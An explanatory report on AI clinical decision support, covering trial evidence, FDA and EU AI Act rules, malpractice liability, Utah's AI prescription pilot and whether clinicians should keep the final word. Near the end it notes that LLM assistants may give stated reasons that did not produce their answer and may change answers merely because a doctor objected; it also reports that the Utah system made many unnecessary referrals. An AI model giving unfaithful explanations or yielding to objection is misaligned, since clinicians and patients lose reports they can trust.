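The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found only 11 studies of such systems in use. Five of them reported patient outcomes.

In the Chinese trial of the chatbot PreA, the chatbot questioned patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report for the specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that, across 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 minutes without it. Patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor, and the specialists rated the reports as helpful. These were the trial's main outcomes, so the trial does not show whether patients became healthier.

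A British trial randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive an AI stethoscope that checks for signs of heart failure and two other heart conditions or to continue as usual (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the practices with the device did not detect significantly more heart failure.

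Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) attributes this to doctors not using the device consistently. Doctors carried out nearly 13,000 examinations with it in a year, in practices with about 700,000 registered patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. But doctors chose whom to examine with it, and they probably chose patients they already suspected of having heart trouble, so the randomised comparison between practices is more reliable.

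Warning clinicians about a risk may not help patients if the clinicians aren't told how to respond. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a randomised trial in which hospital staff saw a patient's changing risk on a screen but had no agreed response to a high score. Patients did no better than those in the comparison group. The software's predictions were also rather weak, so the lack of an agreed response may not be the only reason.

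Breast screening has produced a more favourable result. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, AI marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, so that most went to one radiologist instead of two. In results reported in 2026, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The trial established that screening with AI was no worse, and radiologists had much less work.

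### Why better decisions may not become better outcomes

Suppose that AI Consult really did reduce treatment errors from 57% to 49% of visits, as the first Penda study suggests. Suppose also that an error triples the risk of treatment failure, from 1% to 3%. The expected failure rates are then

without AI: 0.57 × 3% + 0.43 × 1% = 2.14%

with AI: 0.49 × 3% + 0.51 × 1% = 1.98%

So a large improvement in decisions would prevent fewer than two failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 300,000 patients to detect that difference reliably, before allowing for the clustering of patients by officer. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but under these assumptions no plausible reduction in errors could have produced a fall that large. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that showing a meaningful difference would take about 139,000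 people.

Failures are rare partly because most of these patients recover anyway. About 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or an infection. A child who is wrongly given an antibiotic for a cold, for example, will usually be well within two weeks.

Other benefits appear too late to be measured on day 14. Vyonne Njeri, the officer NPR interviewed, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow signal prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may require surgery. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine on day 14. Most people with untreated high blood pressure would also seem fine then, but they may have a stroke many years later.

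Officers who follow only part of the advice weaken the effect further, because they may leave out the part that would help the patient. Officers with and without AI also worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other, which would make the two groups more alike. And patients do not always take the medicine or go to the hospital as advised.

Patients' reports can make worse care look better. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be more satisfied when they get one, whether or not they need it.

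AI is more likely to show a benefit where serious outcomes are common and treatment acts quickly. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, cites a study of 6,848 US patients with pneumonia in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. That software predates LLM assistants. Faster care alone may not improve outcomes. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* describes a stroke network that worked faster after introducing AI, but its patients' outcomes did not measurably improve. That study had no control group.

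Care at Penda may have improved in ways too small or too slow for the trial to detect, or the notes may have improved more than the care. A larger trial could focus on patients whose first note triggers a red alert, because errors fell more among them in the first Penda study. The software can run silently for officers without AI, so researchers could identify these patients in both groups and follow them for six months or more. They would have to identify them early, before officers with AI learned to avoid the alerts and the two groups stopped being comparable.

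## What the law asks of the clinician who decides

Clinicians in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies were free to reject the software's advice. Regulators and courts give that freedom much weight. In the United States, it can exempt software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also makes the clinician an obvious person to sue if a patient is harmed.

### When software escapes FDA review

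The FDA treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and the maker of a device often has to show the agency evidence before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria. The table paraphrases the criteria and applies them to the earlier question about giving Voluven, a brand of starch, to a patient with sepsis.

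| Criterion | The question about Voluven |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing | Met, because the doctor types text. A photograph of a rash would fail |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as records, studies or guidelines | Met if the assistant uses guidelines and published trials |
| It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Probably met, because a doctor asks and then decides |
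| It enables the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, so as not to rely primarily on the advice | Doubtful, because the patient needs treatment urgently |

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that the maker state who the software is for, what information it needs, how it works and how well it performed in tests. The software should also identify its sources, including the date or version of any guideline, and point out missing patient information.

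The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 version had in effect required software to offer a list of options. The FDA still reads the statute that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. One example is software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The guidance does not explain how a maker should establish that only one option is appropriate. Dropping the list requirement may do little harm, because lists often misled the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

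The other main change is mostly a matter of form. The FDA used to exclude software for urgent decisions from the exemption to device rules under the third criterion, and now does so under the fourth. It reasons that automation bias increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt, but software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours cannot.

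### A cited answer under the fourth criterion

Two of the FDA's examples show how much a list of references must include. In the first, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets the fourth criterion because it explains how it selected the studies, provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each, and identifies those that best match the patient. In the second, software ranks treatments for depression in a similar way, but it fails because it neither provides the full reports nor shows which studies best match the patient. The second example appears in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA document.

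Links alone do not meet this standard. An LLM assistant comes close to meeting it if it opens the full text at the relevant passage, gives the guideline's date, and lists the missing facts about the patient. An assistant that uses only abstracts, links to papers behind paywalls, and does not disclose how it chose them looks more like the depression example. Even a good assistant might meet the standard for the yearly zinc test but not for the patient with sepsis.

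How the statute applies depends on the software's intended use, however, so a company can say its assistant is not for emergencies even if emergency physicians use it. The criterion also concerns what the software makes possible, not whether doctors judge the sources correctly, and in the experiment with CORA they often misjudged them.

The guidance mentions AI only as one of the methods that a maker might describe, and it doesn't discuss chatbots for clinicians. Covington goes further and calls it silent on AI. In July 2026, an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). For now, companies that sell LLM assistants to doctors largely decide for themselves whether their products meet the four criteria.

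In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one idea that would let the developer of an underlying model give the FDA confidential information about the model. Makers of medical products could then cite that information in their own applications. The FDA also asks whether AI agents that take several steps with less human review need extra oversight.

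### European rules on oversight and explanation

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI and does not exempt a system because a human oversees it. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. That covers most software sold to inform diagnosis or treatment. It generally does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use, even if doctors consult it about patients.

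Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that this person be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

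Making clinicians aware of the bias may not help much, since planted errors misled even the physicians trained in AI in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act focuses too much on providers and awareness, even though a system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. A hospital could comply on paper by training its doctors but still give them no time to check the system's output.

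Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital or other user of the system must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency but not ordinary diagnostic software, which is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient whom software placed at the back of an emergency queue could demand an explanation under Article 86, but a patient whose cancer went unnoticed because software misread a mammogram could not.

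EU data protection law also offers some protection against decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, these rules might still apply to a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow a risk score, even if a doctor signs the order, but the court did not consider a medical case.

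None of the AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as a European Parliament summary confirms. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the first date applies to Annex III systems and the second to products under EU safety legislation, including medical devices. Article 14 will therefore apply to most diagnostic software from August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the classification of Annex III systems as high-risk, so it probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

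The duties may also be reduced before they apply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements that overlap with those of other laws, including medical device law. EU device law already applies.

### One patient, four outcomes

Whether or not the AI was right, the patient in a US malpractice case has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care (roughly, what a reasonably careful doctor would have done) and that this caused an injury.

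Suppose an 82-year-old woman with healthy kidneys has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Her doctor plans to prescribe the blood thinner apixaban at the usual dose. The US label halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a high creatinine level. An LLM assistant reads her record, finds a weight of 58 kg, and recommends the half dose. The advice is right if she weighs 58 kg, but if someone mistyped 78 kg, the half dose would give her too little protection.

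| | Advice right (58 kg) | Advice wrong (78 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows it** | Correct dose. No negligence, even if she later has a stroke | Dose too low. If she has a stroke, the doctor may be liable for not noticing the weight |
| **Doctor rejects it** | Dose too high. If she bleeds, the doctor may be liable, and the record shows a warning | Correct dose. No negligence, even if she later bleeds |

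"The software told me" is not a complete defence for a doctor who follows wrong advice. The jury would consider whether a careful doctor would have seen that the woman in the room weighed much more than 58 kg. If the doctor instead rejects correct advice, the label alone is enough to show the mistake, but having ignored the recommendation makes it harder to excuse.

The patient may still lose because she can't prove causation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of such patients have a stroke each year on the half dose and 2% on the full dose. Then only one in three strokes on the half dose is due to the error, so her stroke would probably have happened anyway. A court that requires the error to be the more likely cause would reject her claim, but some states allow compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome.

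In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined doctors' liability when the right treatment differs from the standard one. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice risks liability if the patient is harmed, while one who rejects it and gives standard care is generally protected, even if the advice would have helped. Malpractice law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up much of the benefit of a system that is more accurate than they are.

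The standard of care can change. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned of a storm, although most of the industry did not use them. A court could one day apply the same reasoning to a doctor who did not consult an AI system. Courts have traditionally deferred more to ordinary practice in medicine than in other fields, so such a ruling would probably come only after many doctors had adopted these systems.

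### What mock jurors decide

Juries may not reason as legal scholars expect. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Participants apparently gave credit both for standard care and for following the AI, but a doctor given unusual advice cannot do both.

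Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how rarely it misses one | 34.0% |
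| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found it, and participants learned how often its findings are false alarms | 48.8% |

When a radiologist overruled a correct AI, the share of mock jurors who held the radiologist liable was about 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms weakened this effect, though much less in the lung cancer case. Making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist no clear protection unless jurors also learned how accurate the AI was. A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even when the flag is probably false.

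In both experiments, people read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Many malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The studies are therefore better evidence of which facts influence jurors than of how often doctors would lose.

### When the hospital or developer is liable

Few real cases exist to compare these experiments with. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reported finding 51 US court decisions about physical injuries involving software, and much of that software was not AI.

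A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing software without testing it, ignoring reports of errors, or letting the software import the wrong weight for a patient. A patient may have a stronger case against a large hospital than against any one of its doctors.

Claims against developers are harder to win. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, so the rules on defective products are difficult to use. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, so a developer can argue that an adequate warning to the doctor was enough. Contracts may also shift the cost of a claim to the hospital.

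Patients can sometimes overcome these obstacles. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and his family blamed ordering software that had scheduled his oxygen monitoring for the next morning. A federal appeals court revived their claim that the software's design was defective. Makers of software exempt from FDA review also can't use a defence the US Supreme Court recognised in 2008, when it ruled that the strictest form of FDA approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker.

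The EU has made claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. In the apixaban example, this would help the patient only if the software was at fault, rather than the person who mistyped the weight.

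### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little control over. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash stressed the pilots' errors, but automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

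The objection does not apply to every medical error. The doctor in the apixaban example could have looked at the patient or weighed her. But if an assistant left an important trial out of its search, a doctor reading a fluent answer with real citations would have little chance of noticing. In principle, a doctor who took reasonable care is not negligent under malpractice law. The patient then gets no compensation unless the hospital or developer is liable. In practice, the doctor may still be sued and face a jury that already knows the advice was wrong.

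In the US, software can be exempt from FDA review because the doctor is able to check its advice, and the doctor may then be liable for not checking it. Both rules assume that the doctor can check the advice, but if the consultation leaves no time for that, nobody has examined it.

Groups representing healthcare providers told the FDA, in comments on its discussion paper, that developers should be held responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The Federation of State Medical Boards, by contrast, said in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

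The providers have an interest in this outcome, and a doctor with no liability would have less reason to check. It would be fairer to hold liable whoever could have prevented the error. The doctor or hospital would be liable for the wrong weight, and the developer for a model that misread the label. To tell these cases apart, a court would need records of the question, the answer, the passages the software retrieved and the version of the model. Hospitals that don't keep these records may find it hard to show that a mistake was not their doctor's.

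### Decisions that only a clinician may make

Some laws go further and prohibit software from deciding. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws with similar aims in 2025. An Illinois law from the same year prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy.

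SB 1120 does not restrict what a treating doctor may ask an LLM, and a law like it cannot ensure that the human reviewer thinks about the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but a reviewer could work that quickly and still comply with a law that requires only a signature.

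### Software that acts alone

Regulators have also allowed a few AI systems to give results without a clinician's interpretation. One is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to examine retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Its maker accepted liability for the system's performance. The system had a single task, which the company could test in a trial.

Utah is testing an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own rules for promising AI products. The state announced its agreement with Doctronic in January 2026. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system may renew existing prescriptions for up to 90 days but may not issue new ones, change treatment or handle controlled substances. The patient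 answers a chatbot's questions, and the system either proposes a renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

Seven months into Utah's AI prescription pilot, doctors still had to approve every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They would check 10% of cases in the planned second phase and a random sample in the third. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes the pilot as lasting 12 months, so more than half of it had passed without an unsupervised renewal.

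In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the disagreements, and in the end at least one of the two doctors had approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would have renewed 720, of which the first doctor would have held back about 65 and both doctors about 22. The 97% figure favors the system, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review. The system also erred on the side of caution, as doctors considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary.

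Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt in spring 2026. Alan Smith, the board's head, told Perrone that a patient's condition has often changed after six months, and that a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. They regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. But the FDA states that software that advises patients instead of professionals is a device, so Doctronic would find it hard to claim the exemption for decision support once no doctor reviews the renewal.

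Liability is also less settled when there is no doctor between the AI and the patient. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that the pilot's terms have changed to clarify liability, and mentions about 40 proposals for new pilots. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

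### What patients must be told

Whether a doctor has to tell the patient about the AI depends largely on where the doctor practices. Under the ordinary US rules on informed consent, doctors must explain the risks and alternatives of a treatment but need not disclose every source they consulted. Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that these rules probably do not require doctors to mention AI in most cases.

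Texas has gone furthest towards a general duty. Since September 2025, practitioners there who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record have had to tell the patient they are using it and review the records it creates. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI use in care by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

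California's AB 3030 is narrower. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, the message must include a notice saying so and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. In the apixaban example, a doctor in Texas would have to tell the woman about the assistant, but AB 3030 would not require this of a doctor in California. In Utah's pilot, patients must be told that they are dealing with AI, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

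The EU's AI Act will require users of Annex III systems to inform the people affected by the resulting decisions. This duty, like Article 86, does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

A notice helps a patient most if they can act on it. If the doctor told the woman prescribed apixaban, "The software suggests half the usual dose because you weigh 58 kilos," she would know at once if the weight was wrong. A line on a registration form saying that the clinic uses AI would satisfy some disclosure rules but give her no chance to correct the mistake.

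## Should the clinician keep the final word when the machine is more accurate?

Most laws and professional guidelines leave the final decision to a clinician, even on tasks that software does better. The argument against this has three premises: AI alone is more accurate than clinicians on some tasks, clinicians who can overrule it are less accurate than the AI would be alone, and doctors owe their patients the more accurate decision. If all three are true of a task, giving the clinician the final word harms patients.

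### Where the machine is more accurate

The best-known evidence that the machine is more accurate comes from *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which compared physicians with o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. *Science* published the final version in April 2026, without "superhuman" in the title.

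Their most realistic test used the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, according to Fortune (2026). At three stages of each patient's care, o1 and two senior physicians read the same record and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists and could seldom tell which came from the AI. At triage, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The gap narrowed as the records grew. In the 2024 version, which had 79 cases, o1 scored 79.7% at admission and the better physician scored 75.9%.

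The two physicians never saw the patients. They and o1 worked from written notes, so the study did not compare the model with a doctor at the bedside. And o1 depended on what nurses and doctors had already noticed and written down. Diagnosis is also only part of emergency care. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur points out that a model can name the right diagnosis and still suggest needless tests that put the patient at risk.

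A study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, found a much larger gap. The system has one LLM play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost of tests. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right about 83% of the time, compared with about 36% for physicians who could look things up, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article. In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums. GPT-5, used on its own, pursued nerve disease. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy.

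Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the physicians were generalists. In practice, they could have referred such patients to a specialist. The cases were also published in journals because they are hard, so the 36% figure doesn't show how often doctors are right on an ordinary day.

Ordinary visits are the subject of Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, a 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. It covers 461 video visits to a virtual urgent care clinic in June and July 2024. Before each visit, software from the company K Health asked the patient about 25 questions by chat, read the patient's record, and proposed a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The software was not an LLM assistant but a group of models trained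 on earlier visits, with added rules from guidelines. Experienced physicians then rated its proposals and the treating physicians' decisions:

| Rating | AI | Treating physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

About two-thirds of the AI's net advantage came from urinary complaints, which made up only a fifth of the visits. Physicians often treated these without ordering the urine tests that guidelines recommend. For respiratory complaints, the AI's plan was better in 15.9% of visits and the physician's in 11.7%.

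The raters knew which plan came from the AI, and K Health funded the study and employed some of the people who ran it. The software also withheld its advice in 133 of 639 visits with complete records, so the comparison leaves out cases in which its confidence was low. The treating physicians had to scroll down to see the advice, and nobody knows how many did, so the study cannot show what happens when physicians read good advice and reject it.

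AI's advantage also varies by task. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 standard cases. The models were consistently weakest at listing the possible diagnoses, and better at the final diagnosis and at treatment.

### Whether overruling it lowers accuracy

The usual source for the second premise is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, many of them outside medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

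In later experiments with doctors, the AI alone also mostly did better than doctors using it, though the margins were modest. Physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant, were less accurate than CORA alone. Those in Everett and colleagues' trial scored slightly lower than the AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

In the urgent care study, someone who always picked the better plan would have chosen an optimal one in about 86% of visits, compared with 77% for the AI. The AI's plan was the only optimal one in 18.8% of visits, and the physician's in 8.8%. By the earlier break-even condition, a physician who rejected the AI's plan in a tenth of the visits where it was better would have to reject it in only about a fifth of the visits where it was worse to beat the software. So the second premise describes how people use advice today, and better training or design could make it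 false. It's still a good reason not to assume that a doctor's review improves on the machine.

The third premise is ethical. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who wants to believe what the evidence supports should follow a system that judges the evidence better, although they worried that this would conflict with patient-centred medicine. The premise is hard to deny for a question such as whether a mole is a melanoma. A doctor who knowingly used the less accurate of two laboratory tests would need to justify that choice. But many medical decisions have no single answer that is correct for every patient, and a system that is more accurate on average may not be more accurate for a particular patient. Most arguments for the clinician's final word start from one of these two points.

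### What the clinician adds

Clinicians can see and hear things that the record omits. In the urgent care study, physicians did better when patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, or when what the physician saw in the eye or mouth contradicted the questionnaire. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that a man has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction for him.

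People too often think they have spotted a fact that makes a formula's prediction wrong. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a few studies. When a clinician does know something important that the software doesn't, they can enter it and ask for a new prediction. The clinician is then needed to observe the patient, but not necessarily to make the final decision. Entering the information isn't possible, however, when a doctor senses that a patient is seriously ill but can't put the reason into words.

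Treatment also depends on what the patient values. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who has had bad experiences with these drugs and fears another bleed.

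Suppose that treating 100 such patients would prevent three dangerous clots and cause four serious bleeds. Treatment then makes sense only for a patient who considers a clot more than 4/3 times as bad as a bleed. Two people with identical records could reasonably choose differently, even if the estimates of both risks were perfectly accurate.

But these values are the patient's, and doctors are often poor at guessing them. A 2012 report by Albert Mulley and colleagues cited research in which doctors believed that 71% of women with breast cancer would rank keeping the breast as a top priority, while 7% of the women did. Software could ask patients directly. The argument therefore supports giving the patient the last word on such choices, with the clinician explaining the options and checking that the patient has understood them.

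Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a machine has no reasons of its own and cannot bear responsibility, so if a doctor merely passes on its diagnosis, nobody is responsible for a mistake. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, found that most authors it reviewed expect physicians to keep both the authority and the responsibility. Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics. All seven thought clinicians should remain the main decision-makers, some because clinicians are legally accountable.

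Legal accountability is a weak reason for the clinician to keep the final word, because a manufacturer can accept liability, as the maker of IDx-DR did. But accountability also includes explaining the decision. A harmed patient may want an explanation from someone who knew the case, which a company's insurer can't give.

Finally, a second judge might catch rare but gross errors, such as a tenfold overdose, though the urgent care study is discouraging. The AI's plan was potentially harmful in about 13 visits, and in about eight of these the physician's plan was too. These numbers are small and weighted, and some of the physicians may have followed the AI's advice, but independent errors would hardly ever have coincided.

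A doctor who catches some gross errors may still do harm by overruling good advice. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers from a system, 900 are right and two would be fatal. A doctor who reviews them all catches one of the two fatal errors but wrongly overrules 1% of the right answers, or nine. Ordinary errors aside, the review is worthwhile if a fatal error does more than nine times the harm of a needless override, which it normally would. If the doctor wrongly overrules 10% of the right answers, a fatal error must do more than 90 times the harm. This supports giving doctors a veto over dangerous advice rather than a free choice in every case. Software can also enforce some limits itself, such as a maximum dose.

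### When the two disagree

One influential view in philosophy is that when two equally competent people disagree, each should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own. Two doctors can do better than average their opinions, because each can ask for the other's reasons and one may spot the other's mistake.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), considered what happens when the peer a clinician disagrees with is an opaque algorithm. If a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence, the dermatologist cannot find out why the algorithm disagrees and so cannot tell how much weight to give its classification. Grote and Berens thought that deferring could seem reasonable, since developers have probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.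 But they warned that this uncertainty could undermine the clinician's authority.

With LLM assistants, a doctor can now ask for the reasons behind an answer and check some of them against a guideline or the patient. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, and the model may change its answer merely because the doctor objected.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis first. If the AI confirms it, nothing more needs to happen. If the AI contradicts it, the doctor must get a second opinion from another physician. Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees and then dies before explaining why. The doctor can't ignore the colleague's diagnosis, but shouldn't just adopt it either, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

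In the earlier example, the clinician is right 75% of the time and the AI 90%. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Under the rule, a second doctor as good as the first, whose errors are also independent, would settle 225 of these correctly. Adding the 675 cases that the first doctor and the AI both get right gives 900, the same as the AI alone. If the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes, the total is lower. The rule is more accurate than the AI alone only if the second doctor is right in more than 75% of the disputed cases, as a specialist might be. Otherwise, the 300 extra consultations provide a doctor who can give reasons for the decision, but they don't improve on the AI's accuracy.

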